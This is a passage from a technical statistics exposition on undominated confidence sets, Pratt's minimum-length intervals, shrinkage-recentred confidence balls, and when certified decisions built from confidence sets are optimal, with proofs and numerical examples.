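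John Pratt used the identity to find the 95% set with the lowest expected length when the true value is 0. Each t contributes its own term, so the analyst can minimise each term separately by using the most powerful test of t against 0. This test rejects a positive t when Y is low and a negative t when Y is high. The resulting set runs from the lower of Y − 1.645 and 0 to the higher of Y + 1.645 and 0. Its expected length when the true value is 0 is about 3.33, compared with 3.92 for the usual interval.

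The same calculation applies to every other true value, so no 95% set can have an expected length below 3.33 under any truth. But each truth requires a different set to reach this minimum, so no set is shortest under all of them. The set that reaches it when the truth is 0 also tends to be long when the truth is far from 0. If Y = 10, it runs from 0 to 11.645. Frostig and colleagues note that Pratt found this unlimited growth in length unattractive.

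In 1963 Pratt replaced the single point with a prior distribution, θ ~ N(μ, τ²), and minimised expected length averaged over the prior, while still requiring 95% coverage for every θ. Averaging over the prior turns the distribution of Y into N(μ, 1 + τ²). For each t, the analyst therefore uses the most powerful test of N(t, 1) against N(μ, 1 + τ²). Yu and Hoff show that the optimal spending function solves

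Φ⁻¹(αw(t)) − Φ⁻¹(α(1 − w(t))) = 2(t − μ)/τ².

When the prior variance τ² is 1/4, w rises steeply, from 0.5 at the prior mean to about 0.88 at 0.1 above it and 0.997 at 0.25 above it. Nearly all the tests are therefore almost one-sided, with their power directed towards μ.

If Y equals the prior mean μ, Pratt's interval has a width of 3.29, about 84% of the usual 3.92. Yu and Hoff report that its expected width is 15% lower than usual when the truth is μ, which is close to the minimum possible expected width of 3.33. The interval becomes wider than the usual one once Y is more than about 2.3 from μ, and at a distance of 5 its width is 6.27. Its false coverage can then be very high. If the truth is μ + 5, Pratt's interval almost always contains the wrong value μ + 1, while the usual interval contains it in about 2% of samples.

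The table compares four 95% sets for the same observation.

| Set | Share w(t) | Y = −5 | Y = 0 | Y = 1.8 | Y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 1/2 | −6.96 to −3.04 | −1.96 to 1.96 | −0.16 to 3.76 | 3.04 to 6.96 |
| Lower bound | 0 | above −6.64 | above −1.64 | above 0.16 | above 3.36 |
| Direction-preferring interval, simplest version | 0 for t ≤ 0, 1/2 for t > 0 | −6.64 to 0 | −1.64 to 1.96 | 0 to 3.76 | 3.04 to 6.96 |
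| Pratt's interval, prior mean 0 and variance 1/4 | rises from 0 to 1 | −6.64 to −0.37 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −0.04 to 3.44 | 0.37 to 6.64 |

A bad prior makes Pratt's interval long but does not affect its coverage. Other priors give other exact 95% sets. Cortinovis and Caron show that the set's width stays bounded if the prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution. As the observation becomes more extreme, the set approaches the usual interval if the prior has power-law tails, but stays lopsided if the tails are exponential.

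The undominated class is large even for an analyst who cares only about expected length. Cortinovis and Caron (2025) state in *FAB-PPI* that, for any prior not concentrated on a single point, exactly one set minimises the average expected length. This set must be undominated in expected length, because any set at least as short in expectation under every truth would have an average at least as low and would therefore be the same set. Each choice of μ and τ² gives a different spending function and so a different undominated set.

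### Undominated by which criterion?

The size of the undominated class depends on how the analyst compares sets. The most permissive criterion is inclusion, under which one set dominates another only if it is contained in the other on every dataset and is strictly smaller on some. A set whose coverage is exactly 1−α under every truth cannot be dominated under this criterion, because any real reduction would drop some value in samples where that value is true, and coverage would fall below 1−α.

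Even a confidence set that ignores the data can be undominated. Andrews and Chen mention a trivial set that is empty with probability α and otherwise contains every parameter value. Its coverage is exactly 1−α, so no valid set lies strictly inside it. It can still do worse than another set on false coverage, the probability of containing a wrong value. For a normal mean at the 95% level, the trivial set contains each wrong value with probability 0.95, while the usual interval contains each with a lower probability.

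Comparing sets by expected size rules out even more sets than false coverage does. By the Ghosh–Pratt identity, a set with lower false coverage over a range of wrong values, and no higher false coverage elsewhere, also has a lower expected size. But a set with a lower expected size can have higher false coverage at some wrong values. For example, the set with the gap between 0 and 1.355 is undominated in false coverage, but it has infinite length on every dataset, so the usual interval has a shorter expected length whatever the true value is.

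Under V. M. Joshi's 1969 criterion, one set beats another if it is no larger on any dataset, covers the true value at least as often under every truth, and is strictly better in one of these respects. Other statisticians combine coverage and size in a single loss, such as the one Casella and Hwang (2012) describe in *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures*, which equals a constant times the volume, minus 1 if the set contains the truth. *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation* (2012) objects that coverage and volume are too different to add, and recommends Pratt's approach of fixing the coverage and minimising a weighted average of expected length. This approach suits certificates better, since the user fixes the level in advance and has no use for a set that falls short of it.

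Researchers sometimes knowingly choose a dominated set. Frostig and colleagues recommend a version of their interval that limits how long the acceptance regions can be. Its spending function falls at one point, so the inverted set has a gap for some estimates just below 0. They fill the gap, which makes the result easier to read but larger than necessary. Similarly, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, build their intervals from e-variables they know are inadmissible. They show that the standard e-variable and many others are admissible for the mean of data whose tails are no heavier than those of a given normal distribution. But the admissible improvements on the e-variables they use may not give intervals with an explicit formula.

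### Boxes, balls and ellipsoids

With several parameters, the analyst can also vary the shape of each acceptance region. As Owen recounts, Birnbaum showed that for exponential families, a broad class of models that includes the normal and the binomial, a test of a single parameter point can be admissible only if its acceptance region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For the same families, Charles Stein's 1956 theorem shows that every closed convex acceptance region gives an admissible test when the parameter can lie anywhere in the space.

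To prove the converse, let A be a closed convex acceptance region for the point t, and compare its test with a different test of the same level. The second test must accept some datasets outside A, since otherwise it would reject t too often. Because A is closed and convex, a flat boundary separates it from some of these datasets. As the true parameter moves away from t, at right angles to this boundary and away from A, the datasets beyond the boundary become overwhelmingly more likely than those in A. When the parameter is far enough from t, the second test therefore accepts t more often than the first, so it has less power there and cannot dominate.

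In the two-option example, where the standard errors are 1 and 3, one 95% set is the ellipse of points with (X1 − θ1)² + (X2 − θ2)²/9 ≤ 5.99. Another is the box of points within 2.24 standard errors of both estimates. Both sets come from convex acceptance regions, so both are undominated in false coverage. The box is better at excluding points that are wrong about only one option. If θ1 is wrong by four standard errors and θ2 is right, the box contains the wrong point with probability 0.038 and the ellipse with probability 0.043. If the same distance is split equally between the two options, the probability is 0.077 for the box and still 0.043 for the ellipse. But the ellipse has a smaller expected size, because its area is about 56 on every dataset, compared with about 60 for the box.

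The one-sided sets behind the certificates in this example are also undominated. They are formed by subtracting a margin m1 from the first estimate and m2 from the second, so the test of a point (t1, t2) accepts when X1 ≤ t1 + m1 and X2 ≤ t2 + m2. This region is a closed, convex quadrant, so every pair of margins with Φ(m1)Φ(m2/3) = 0.95 gives an undominated set. For example, both margins can be 4.935, or they can be 1.955 and 5.864. The analyst can also use a different pair for each point (t1, t2). Having many undominated sets does not by itself imply that there are many undominated decisions, because a certificate depends on its set only through the worst-case loss.

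Owen's example shows why someone might prefer one convex region to another. A study of ageing in mice measured 8,932 genes in 16 tissues to find which genes change their activity with age. The researchers expected such a gene to change mostly in the same direction across tissues. R. A. Fisher's standard two-sided test treats all patterns of signs alike, while a 1934 test by Karl Pearson is more sensitive to effects that share a sign. Statisticians had dismissed Pearson's test as inadmissible for over fifty years because Birnbaum had misread a description of it and analysed a different test. Owen proved that Pearson's test has a convex acceptance region for normal data, which makes it admissible. It has more power than Fisher's test against some alternatives and less against others.

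Stein's result needs an unrestricted parameter space because its proof uses true parameter values arbitrarily far away in any direction. Owen credits Matthes and Truax with showing in 1967 that this condition is necessary. Restricting the parameter's possible values can therefore make some convex regions inadmissible. Tsai (2024), in *Towards a unified theory for testing statistical hypothesis*, studies tests of whether several normal means are all zero against the alternative that some are positive and none is negative, when the covariances are unknown. Hotelling's T² test, the standard test against unrestricted alternatives, is inadmissible in this problem.

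Tsai also shows that the answer can depend on the definition of admissibility. One test designed for these positive alternatives is dominated by another test of the same level, which always rejects at least as often. But the second test also rejects more often when all the means are zero, while staying within its level. If lower error under the null hypothesis counts as an advantage, the second test no longer dominates the first, and Tsai proves that no other test does either. Confidence sets of a fixed level only have to meet that level, so coverage above 1−α does not count as an advantage when comparing false coverage.

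### Improving on the usual ball

Some familiar confidence sets are dominated when sets are compared by coverage and volume. Suppose X is a normal estimate of a mean θ in p dimensions, with independent components of variance 1. The usual confidence set is the ball of all points within a distance c of X. As Casella and Hwang recount, Lawrence Brown in 1966 and Joshi in 1967 proved that this ball is inadmissible in three or more dimensions. Joshi proved in 1969 that it is admissible in one or two dimensions.

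These results assume a known variance. Leeb and Kabaila (2018), in *Admissibility of the usual confidence set for the mean*, extended the admissibility result for one and two dimensions to an unknown variance, which had been an open problem for decades. Therefore, if an interval based on model selection or shrinkage is never longer than the usual interval and is shorter on some datasets, it must have lower coverage for some parameter values. For three or more dimensions and an unknown variance, earlier researchers had reported strong numerical evidence that the usual set can be improved, but Leeb and Kabaila note that a general proof was still missing.

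Brown and Joshi proved that better sets exist without exhibiting one. Hwang and Casella did so in 1982 for four or more dimensions, and in 1984 for three. They keep the radius c but move the centre of the ball from X towards the origin, to

(1 − a/|X|²)⁺ X,

where |X| is the distance of X from the origin, a is a positive constant and the plus sign means that a negative factor counts as 0. This is a version of the James–Stein estimator, which has a lower expected squared error than X in three or more dimensions.

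The new ball has the same volume as the old one, so only its coverage matters. If the true mean θ is the origin, recentring with a = 1 in three dimensions raises the coverage from 95% to about 97.9%. If θ is very far from the origin, the centre hardly moves and the coverage is close to 95%. Coverage depends only on the distance of θ from the origin, and Hwang and Casella showed that it never increases with this distance if a is small enough. Since it approaches 95% at infinity, it can't be lower than 95% anywhere.

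The usual ball is nevertheless undominated in false coverage in every dimension, because its acceptance regions are also balls, which are closed and convex. The two results are consistent because the recentred ball has the same volume as the usual ball and so, by the Ghosh–Pratt identity, the same total false coverage. The recentred ball contains some wrong values less often than the usual ball and others more often.

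More than one set achieves this improvement. Hwang and Casella's proof works for every a between 0 and some upper limit, and the problem gives no reason to prefer the origin, so an analyst could equally well move the centre towards any other fixed point. Two analysts who choose different points will have balls of equal volume, but each ball will have its highest coverage when the true value is near its own point, so neither dominates the other.

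Since recentring leaves coverage above 95%, statisticians have also looked for smaller sets. Casella and Hwang review several:

- James Berger proposed an ellipsoid based on a Bayesian posterior distribution in 1980.
- Casella and Hwang's own 1983 set is a recentred ball whose radius depends on the data.
- Nobuo Shinozaki's 1989 set was the first with a full proof that it improves on both volume and coverage, but its gains are often smaller than those of the two earlier sets.
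- Tseng and Brown's 1997 set has exactly the required coverage under every truth and a smaller volume than the usual ball, but the analyst can only compute its shape numerically.
- Richard Samworth's 2005 set compares well with Casella and Hwang's, and is smaller mainly when X is close to the origin.

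## Do many undominated confidence sets give many undominated decisions?

Andrews and Chen call it "intuitive" that optimal certified decisions are not unique, since most problems have many undominated confidence sets. This inference needs an argument, and in some problems it fails. Different sets lead to the same certificate if every action has the same worst-case loss over each of them. An undominated set can also lead to a certificate that is easy to improve.

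### One treatment

Andrews and Chen give an example in which a decision-maker either enrols a whole population in a job training programme (a = 1) or enrols nobody (a = 0). The loss is −aθ, where θ is the unknown benefit, and the data are one estimate Y ~ N(θ, 1). Enrolling nobody always gives a loss of 0. Enrolling everyone gives a worst-case loss of minus the lower end of the confidence set. The guaranteed value of the as-if decision therefore depends only on the lower end of the set. It equals the lower end if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

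The usual 95% interval gives a guaranteed value of max(0, Y − 1.96), and the one-sided lower bound gives max(0, Y − 1.645). The value from the lower bound is never smaller, and it is larger whenever Y exceeds 1.645, which can happen whatever the truth is. The decision based on the lower bound therefore beats the one based on the interval. If Y = 1.8, the lower bound supports enrolling everyone, with a guaranteed value of 0.155, while the interval supports enrolling nobody.

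The usual interval is still undominated in false coverage, like every set that comes from a spending function. Its tests use half of the error probability to exclude values of θ that are too high, which does not improve this certificate.

The same happens with any spending function that assigns a constant share w of the error probability to low values of Y. The lower end of the set is Y − z(1 − 0.05(1 − w)), which falls as w rises. Varying w gives a continuum of undominated sets, but the certificate from w = 0 beats all the others.

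Other undominated sets have the same certificate as the lower bound. Let w be 0 for t ≥ −1 and any fixed share up to 1/2 for t < −1. Each share gives a different undominated set, but the sets differ only in which values below −1 they contain. The test of such a value accepts only when Y is below 0.96, and for those Y the as-if decision is to enrol nobody, with a guaranteed value of 0, so the certificate is the same for every share. Andrews and Chen show that this certificate is optimal, in a sense that relies on there being one parameter and a loss that never rises as it increases.

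If the loss is regret instead, the same two sets can give decisions neither of which dominates the other. Andrews and Chen calculate that the as-if decision over the usual interval is to enrol everyone when Y is positive, with a regret certificate of max(0, 1.96 − |Y|). Over the one-sided set, the regret from enrolling nobody could be unlimited, so the as-if decision is always to enrol everyone, with a certificate of max(0, 1.645 − Y). If θ = 3, the certificate is above zero in about 9% of samples with the one-sided set and about 15% with the interval. If θ = −3, it is still above zero in about 15% of samples with the interval, but almost always with the one-sided set.

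### Which sets matter with two options

In the two-option example, where the standard errors are 1 and 3, some undominated sets also give poor certificates. The 95% ellipse, the two-sided box and the one-sided set with proportional margins are all undominated in false coverage. The ellipse extends 2.448 standard errors below each estimate, so its as-if decision guarantees the larger of X1 − 2.448 and X2 − 7.343. The box guarantees the larger of X1 − 2.236 and X2 − 6.709, which is higher on every dataset. The one-sided set guarantees the larger of X1 − 1.955 and X2 − 5.864, which is higher still.

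The ellipse and the box do worse because their tests also reject when the estimates are too low. Tsai's proof that Hotelling's T² test is inadmissible against upward alternatives relies on the same weakness. The T² test's acceptance region is a bounded ellipsoid, while the tests in Eaton's essentially complete class accept every dataset in an unbounded cone that points away from the alternatives.

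Restricting attention to one-sided sets still does not leave a single best rule, because the equal-margin and proportional-margin rules are incomparable. The proportional margins guarantee about 2.98 more when option 1 is far better, and the equal margins guarantee about 0.93 more when option 2 is far better.

These are two cases of a general rule. Let α1 and α2 be the probabilities that the bounds for options 1 and 2 are too high, and choose them so that

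(1 − α1)(1 − α2) = 0.95.

The margins are m1 = z(1 − α1) and m2 = 3z(1 − α2). The analyst recommends the option with the larger lower bound and guarantees

G = max(X1 − m1, X2 − m2).

Each choice of α1 between 0 and 0.05 fixes α2 and gives one such rule, which we call a split. The table shows five splits, with their results for X1 = 2 and X2 = 4.

| α1 | α2 | Margin for option 1 | Margin for option 2 | Recommendation | Guaranteed value |
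|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 0.05 | 4.935 | 4.935 | option 2 | −0.935 |
| 0.01 | 0.0404 | 2.326 | 5.238 | option 1 | −0.326 |
| 0.0253 | 0.0253 | 1.955 | 5.864 | option 1 | 0.045 |
| 0.04 | 0.0104 | 1.751 | 6.933 | option 1 | 0.249 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.645 | infinite | option 1 | 0.355 |

The last row shows the analyst who ignores option 2. On these data, the recommendation changes from option 2 to option 1 once α1 exceeds about 0.0015.

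The analyst has to fix the split before seeing the data. Someone who picked the most favourable split after seeing the estimates would report the larger of X1 − 1.645 and X2 − 4.935, which is the invalid bound from the start of the example.

The splits give a continuum of rules, none of which weakly dominates another. Of any two splits, the one with the smaller margin for option 1 has the larger margin for option 2, because the product is fixed. When option 1 is far enough ahead, both rules almost always recommend it, and the rule with the smaller margin for option 1 has the higher median guaranteed value. When option 2 is far enough ahead, the other rule has the higher median.

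With n options and independent estimates, the analyst chooses n error probabilities with (1 − α1)···(1 − αn) = 0.95, so n − 1 of them are free. If two splits differ, each allows more error than the other for at least one option, so the same argument shows that they are incomparable.

### Why no certified decision beats a split

Birnbaum and Stein's theorem on convex acceptance regions shows that no other certified decision beats any of the splits. The splits' incomparability is not enough to show this, because it only concerns how they compare with each other.

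Take any split, with guaranteed value G. Suppose another certified decision, with guaranteed value H, weakly dominates it. Then, for every number t and under every truth, H is at least as likely as G to exceed t. We can show that H and G are equal on almost every dataset.

Suppose the two options are equally good, with θ1 = θ2 = t. Any recommendation is then worth exactly t, so a guaranteed value above t is false whichever option the rival recommends. Since the rival is valid at the 95% level, P(H > t) is at most 0.05. The split has no error probability left over:

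P(G > t) = 1 − P(X1 ≤ t + m1) · P(X2 ≤ t + m2) = 1 − (1 − α1)(1 − α2) = 0.05.

Each rule gives a level 0.05 test of the point (t, t) that rejects when the rule's guaranteed value exceeds t. The rival weakly dominates the split, so the rival's test has at least as much power as the split's against every other pair of values.

The theorem shows that such a rival test must be the same test. Stein (1956), in *The Admissibility of Hotelling's T²-Test*, proved it for hypotheses that specify a single parameter point, using a method he credited to Birnbaum and Lehmann. Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, state a more general version with three conditions, and the split meets them all:

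- **The data come from an exponential family.** The density must be proportional, for each parameter value, to exp(η1T1 + η2T2) with respect to a fixed measure. For two independent normal estimates with known standard errors, T1 and T2 are the estimates themselves, and the natural parameters are η1 = θ1 and η2 = θ2/9.
- **The acceptance region is closed and convex.** The split accepts (t, t) when X1 ≤ t + m1 and X2 ≤ t + m2, which is a closed quadrant.
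- **There are distant alternatives in the relevant directions.** If the acceptance region contains no points with a1x1 + a2x2 > c, the alternatives must include natural parameters arbitrarily far out in the direction (a1, a2). The quadrant extends without limit to the left and downwards, so this matters only for directions in which neither a1 nor a2 is negative. Since θ1 and θ2 can be any real numbers, the alternatives include points arbitrarily far out in all of these directions.

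Under these conditions, a rival test with at least as much power everywhere must have an acceptance region that lies inside the quadrant, apart from a set of probability zero. When θ1 = θ2 = t, the quadrant has probability exactly 0.95 and the rival's region has probability at least 0.95, so the two regions can differ only on a set of probability zero. H therefore exceeds t on the same datasets as G, apart from that set.

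This holds for every t. If H and G differ on a dataset, then some rational t has one of them above it and the other at or below it. For each rational t, such datasets have probability zero, and there are only countably many rational numbers, so H equals G with probability one. The rival therefore has the same certificate as the split and does not beat it. Lehmann and Romano note that the theorem also covers randomised tests, so the rival cannot gain by randomising.

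Every split is therefore undominated among all certified decisions, however they choose an action or calculate a bound. The result also covers the analyst who always recommends option 1, because the acceptance region is then the half-plane X1 ≤ t + 1.645, which is also closed and convex and has probability exactly 0.95. The proof determines only the certificate, so it leaves open whether a different recommendation could sometimes have the same certificate.

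The proof also shows why the two-sided box and the ellipse fall short. When the options are equally good, the guaranteed value exceeds their common value in only about 2.5% of samples for the box and about 1.4% for the ellipse. Both leave some of the allowed error probability unused, and a split would use it to give a higher guarantee.

The problem of splitting the error probability also arises when researchers pool several studies and combine independent p-values into one test. Owen reports that statisticians have known since Birnbaum's 1954 paper that no single combination is best. The split with α1 = α2 corresponds to Tippett's 1931 method, which rejects when the smallest p-value is small enough. *An adaptively weighted statistic for detecting differential gene expression* (2011) also uses Birnbaum's theorem to classify such methods. It finds that the test based on the smallest p-value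 is admissible because its acceptance region is convex, while the test based on the largest p-value is inadmissible.

### Dividing a budget between the options

Suppose the analyst can also divide a budget, putting a share a into option 2 and the rest into option 1. The value is then (1 − a)θ1 + aθ2, which equals t for every a when θ1 = θ2 = t. The same proof therefore still applies, and no rival can beat a split by dividing the budget.

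Division does, however, add new undominated rules. Andrews and Chen mention confidence sets that cover the value of every mixture at once. In this example the estimate for a share a has a standard error of

s(a) = √((1 − a)² + 9a²),

and the bounds (1 − a)X1 + aX2 − 2.057 s(a) all hold together with probability 0.95. The analyst picks the share with the highest bound. With X1 = 2 and X2 = 4, this share is about 0.20 and the guaranteed value is about 0.34, compared with 0.045 for the proportional margins. When option 1 is far better, the new rule guarantees about 0.10 less than the proportional margins do.

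The new rule accepts (t, t) on a region that looks like a quadrant with its corner rounded off. This region is closed and convex and has a probability of exactly 0.95 when θ1 = θ2 = t, so the same proof shows that the rule is undominated. The proof also works for any other closed, convex region that has this probability and contains every point below and to the left of each of its points. With division, there is a different undominated rule for every such shape, while the splits available without division form a family with one free number.

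### Other data, parameter spaces and losses

Independence of the estimates matters only for calculating the margins. If the estimates are correlated and their covariance matrix is known, the data still come from an exponential family and the acceptance region is still a quadrant. The analyst then chooses margins that give the quadrant a probability of exactly 0.95.

The argument also works when the analyst estimates the standard errors from independent normal samples. The margins then become multiples of the estimated standard errors. The argument still holds because, as Lehmann and Romano show, the one-sided t-test has a convex acceptance region in terms of the sample mean and the sum of squares, and suitable distant alternatives exist.

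Discrete data, such as counts of successes, are more of a problem because a rule without randomisation usually cannot bring the error probability to exactly 5% for every t. The rival's acceptance region must still lie inside the split's, but it may be strictly smaller, and then the rival's guaranteed value is sometimes higher.

The proof also assumes that the options can be equally good. In an earlier variant of the example, the analyst knew that option 2 was worth at least 1 more than option 1. The proof does not apply there, and its conclusion is false, because an analyst who always recommends option 1 can guarantee exactly 1 more by switching to option 2.

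A lower limit on the options' values barely affects the proof, which uses only distant alternatives with high values. For example, if the values cannot be negative, the analyst should replace any negative guaranteed value with 0, and the proof then applies for every t from 0 upwards. An upper limit is a bigger problem. In Andrews and Chen's neighbourhood example, the outcomes are income ranks between 0 and 1, so there are no distant alternatives and the theorem does not apply. There may then be more powerful tests than some of those behind a split, but this would not show that the split is dominated. A dominating certificate would have to combine such tests into one guarantee that is also valid when the options differ.

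With other losses, even a sensible rule can be dominated. Suppose launching a programme yields 1 if two effects are both real and −1 if either is zero, and not launching yields 0. An analyst launches and guarantees a value of 1 if both effects have two-sided p-values of at most 0.05, and otherwise does not launch and guarantees 0. The guarantee fails only if the analyst launches when either effect is zero, which happens with probability at most 0.05.

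*Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) shows how to improve on the test behind this rule by also rejecting when both p-values are at least 0.95. If one effect is zero, its p-value is uniformly distributed, so the chance of a rejection is still at most 0.05 whatever the other p-value is. An analyst who used this test would launch more often under every truth and keep a valid guarantee, so the new rule beats the old one. But the extra launches happen when both estimates are within about 0.06 standard errors of zero, where there is the least reason to believe in either effect. Wang and Owen do not recommend their improvement. They prefer to compare only monotone tests, which never stop rejecting when a p-value falls, and the original test is admissible among these.

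## When is there a single best certified decision?

The two-option problem has many undominated decisions because a test that is good at detecting a high θ1 is worse at detecting a high θ2. This conflict disappears if there is only one unknown parameter and the loss never rises as the parameter rises. The analyst then needs only a lower bound for the parameter, and in many models one lower bound is better than all others.

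### The most accurate lower bound

A lower bound θ̂(Y) of level 1−α satisfies P(θ̂(Y) ≤ θ) ≥ 1−α under every truth. It is uniformly most accurate if, for every other lower bound θ̃(Y) of the same level, every t > 0 and every truth,

P( θ̂(Y) ≤ θ − t ) ≤ P( θ̃(Y) ≤ θ − t ).

When a most accurate lower bound exists, no other valid bound is less likely to fall short of the true value by t or more. According to Lehmann and Romano, it also minimises the expected value of every penalty that grows with the shortfall. For a single observation Y ~ N(θ, 1), the most accurate 95% lower bound is Y − 1.645. It falls short by 1 or more in 74% of samples, compared with 83% for Y − 1.96, the lower end of the usual two-sided interval.

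The reason no bound does better comes from hypothesis testing. A lower bound excludes the value t whenever the bound is above t, so it serves as a test of t against higher values. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test of t against a single higher value θ1 rejects t for the datasets with the highest ratio of the density under θ1 to the density under t, up to a total probability of α under t. Lehmann and Romano compare this to a buyer on a limited budget who ranks goods by value per dollar.

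In general, the ranking of datasets depends on θ1. For the normal model, however, the ratio is

exp( (θ1 − t)y − (θ1² − t²)/2 ),

which rises with y for every θ1 above t. Every alternative therefore ranks the datasets in the same order, and the test that rejects when Y > t + 1.645 is most powerful against all of them. Inverting these tests gives the bound Y − 1.645.

A model has a monotone likelihood ratio in a statistic T if, for every pair of parameter values, the density at the higher value divided by the density at the lower value never decreases as T increases. In *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, Karlin and Rubin (1956) give the normal, binomial and Poisson models as examples. Lehmann and Romano prove that such a model has a uniformly most accurate lower confidence bound at every level if the distribution function of T is continuous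 in both its argument and the parameter.

The Cauchy model, whose density is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, does not have this property. An observation of 2 is 2.5 times as likely if θ = 1 as if θ = 0, while an observation of 10 is only 1.23 times as likely. If the alternative is θ = 10, these ratios become 0.08 and 101. The most powerful tests of θ = 0 against θ = 1 and against θ = 10 therefore reject θ = 0 for different datasets, so no lower bound is uniformly most accurate.

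Counts need an extra step because their distribution is not continuous. Suppose a new treatment cures 9 of 10 patients. If the cure probability were 0.606, 9 or more cures would occur 5% of the time, so 0.606 is a valid 95% lower bound. To obtain the most accurate bound, Lehmann and Romano add an independent random number between 0 and 1 to the count. With 9 cures, the bound then lies between 0.606 and 0.741, depending on the random number. Few analysts would accept a guarantee that depends on a random draw unrelated to the patients, so they usually report the bound without randomisation, which is lower than it needs to be.

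### From the best bound to the best certificate

Andrews and Chen prove that a most accurate lower bound leads to an optimal certified decision under certain conditions. Write L*(θ) for the lowest loss that any action could have at θ. Their Theorem 4 assumes the following:

- The parameter θ is a single number, and its possible values form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
- For every action, the loss never rises as θ rises, and it is right-continuous, so it has no sudden jump just above any value of θ.
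- For every θ, some action attains the loss L*(θ).
- A uniformly most accurate lower bound θ̂(Y) exists at level 1−α.

The analyst makes the as-if decision over all possible values from θ̂(Y) upwards. Every action has its worst loss at θ̂(Y), so the analyst chooses the action that would be best if θ were equal to the bound. The certificate is R(Y) = L*(θ̂(Y)). The theorem states that, for any other certified decision (δ̃, R̃) of the same level, every truth and every r > L*(θ),

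P( R(Y) ≥ r ) ≤ P( R̃(Y) ≥ r ).

The restriction to r > L*(θ) makes this slightly weaker than full weak dominance. A certificate below L*(θ) is false whatever the action, so at lower values of r another rule can do better only by issuing false certificates more often. Without the restriction, the theorem would fail, because a rule that ignores the data and issues an impossibly low certificate in 5% of samples would do better there.

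The proof converts the rival certificate into a lower bound. Let θ̃(Y) be the smallest parameter value at which the rival certificate would be correct:

θ̃(Y) = min { θ : L(δ̃(Y), θ) ≤ R̃(Y) }.

Let θ̃(Y) be the smallest θ at which the rival certificate would be correct. Since the loss never rises with θ, the certificate would also be correct at every higher value. Compactness and right-continuity ensure that this minimum exists unless the certificate would be correct at no θ, in which case we let θ̃(Y) be the largest possible value of θ. Whenever the certificate is correct at the true θ, θ̃(Y) ≤ θ. The certificate is correct with probability at least 1−α, so θ̃(Y) is a valid lower bound.

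If the set is not empty, then

L*(θ̃(Y)) ≤ L(δ̃(Y), θ̃(Y)) ≤ R̃(Y).

If it is empty, L*(θ̃(Y)) is at most L*(θ) and therefore below r. In both cases, L*(θ̃(Y)) can only reach r if R̃(Y) does.

The last step uses the accuracy of θ̂. Since L* never rises with θ, L*(θ̂(Y)) can only reach r if θ̂(Y) falls far enough below the true θ. The most accurate bound is no more likely than θ̃ to fall that far, so

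P( L*(θ̂(Y)) ≥ r ) ≤ P( L*(θ̃(Y)) ≥ r ) ≤ P( R̃(Y) ≥ r ).

The probability on the left is P(R(Y) ≥ r), which completes the proof.

The bound does not depend on the loss function, so the same bound gives the best certificate to every user whose loss meets the conditions. Suppose the lower bound on a programme's benefit θ is 0.6. If a user must choose between enrolling everyone and enrolling nobody, they enrol everyone and guarantee a value of 0.6. Another user can enrol any share a of the population at a cost of a²/2, so the value is aθ − a²/2. This user enrols 60% and guarantees 0.18. Andrews and Chen point out that confidence sets let users derive certificates even for decision problems that the analyst does not know about.

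### The single treatment

In the job training example, with loss −aθ and a standard error of σ, the lowest attainable loss is −max(0, θ). The best rule is the one based on the one-sided lower bound, which treats when Y exceeds 1.645σ and certifies a loss of at most

−max(0, Y − 1.645σ).

The theorem shows that this rule does at least as well as every other certified decision, not only the one based on the usual interval. For example, if σ = 1 and θ = 3, then in 64% of samples the rule guarantees a benefit greater than 1. The rule based on the usual interval does so in 52% of samples, and no other 95% certified decision does so in more than 64%.

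The theorem does not strictly cover this example, because θ can be any real number and the real line is not compact. But the proof needs compactness only to ensure that θ̃ exists, and here we can let θ̃ be infinite. If a rival treats, its certificate is correct from θ = −R̃(Y) upwards, so the minimum exists. If it does not treat, its loss is 0, and its certificate is correct either everywhere or nowhere. We set θ̃ to −∞ if it is correct everywhere and to +∞ if it is correct nowhere, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If the benefit is instead known to lie between −10 and 10, the theorem applies directly, and the only change to the rule is that it never guarantees more than 10.

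The best certificate is unique in this example. Suppose a rival's certificate has the same distribution at every r above L*(θ). For each g ≥ 0, the datasets on which the rival guarantees more than g form the rejection region of a most powerful test of θ = g. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, only one such test exists for normal data, apart from differences of probability zero, so the rival must report the same certificate on almost every dataset.

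The recommendation is unique here too. When θ is positive, the certificate fails in exactly 5% of samples, so a rival has no error allowance left for datasets where it certifies a benefit but does not treat. When θ is just below zero, the certificate fails in almost 5% of samples, so a rival cannot treat on more datasets either.

With more actions, the best certificate may not determine a single recommendation. Suppose the analyst can also recommend waiting until θ is known and then, if worthwhile, enrolling everyone at an extra cost of 2. The value of waiting is max(0, θ − 2), which never exceeds max(0, θ), so the best certificate is the same as before. When Y is below 1.645σ, waiting and enrolling nobody tie with a certified loss of 0, even though waiting is never worse and is better whenever θ exceeds 2.

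Wald's criterion does not select a single rule even in this simple problem. Karlin and Rubin showed that, in models with a monotone likelihood ratio, one can consider only monotone rules, which here means treating when Y exceeds some threshold. Lehmann and Romano show that no threshold can be discarded, because for any two thresholds, each has lower expected loss than the other at some values of θ. With σ = 1, for example, a threshold of 0 gives an expected benefit of 0.84 if θ = 1, while a threshold of 1.645 gives 0.26. If θ = −1, the expected harm is 0.16 with a threshold of 0 and 0.004 with 1.645. Lehmann and Romano describe fixing the significance level as a simple way to select one rule from this class. A certified decision has a fixed level from the start, which is why a single threshold can be best.

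### Losses that can rise with the parameter

If the loss is regret, it can rise with θ. The regret is max(0, −θ) from treating and max(0, θ) from not treating. If the confidence interval contains 0, the worst regret from treating is the distance from 0 to the lower end, and the worst regret from not treating is the distance from 0 to the upper end. The as-if decision is to treat if the lower end is closer to 0.

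With the usual interval, the analyst treats whenever Y is positive and certifies a regret of at most max(0, 1.96σ − |Y|). The recommendation is the same at any confidence level. If Y = 1 and σ = 1, the analyst treats and certifies a regret of at most 0.96. Under the best rule for the loss −aθ, the analyst would not treat on the same data, because Y is below 1.645.

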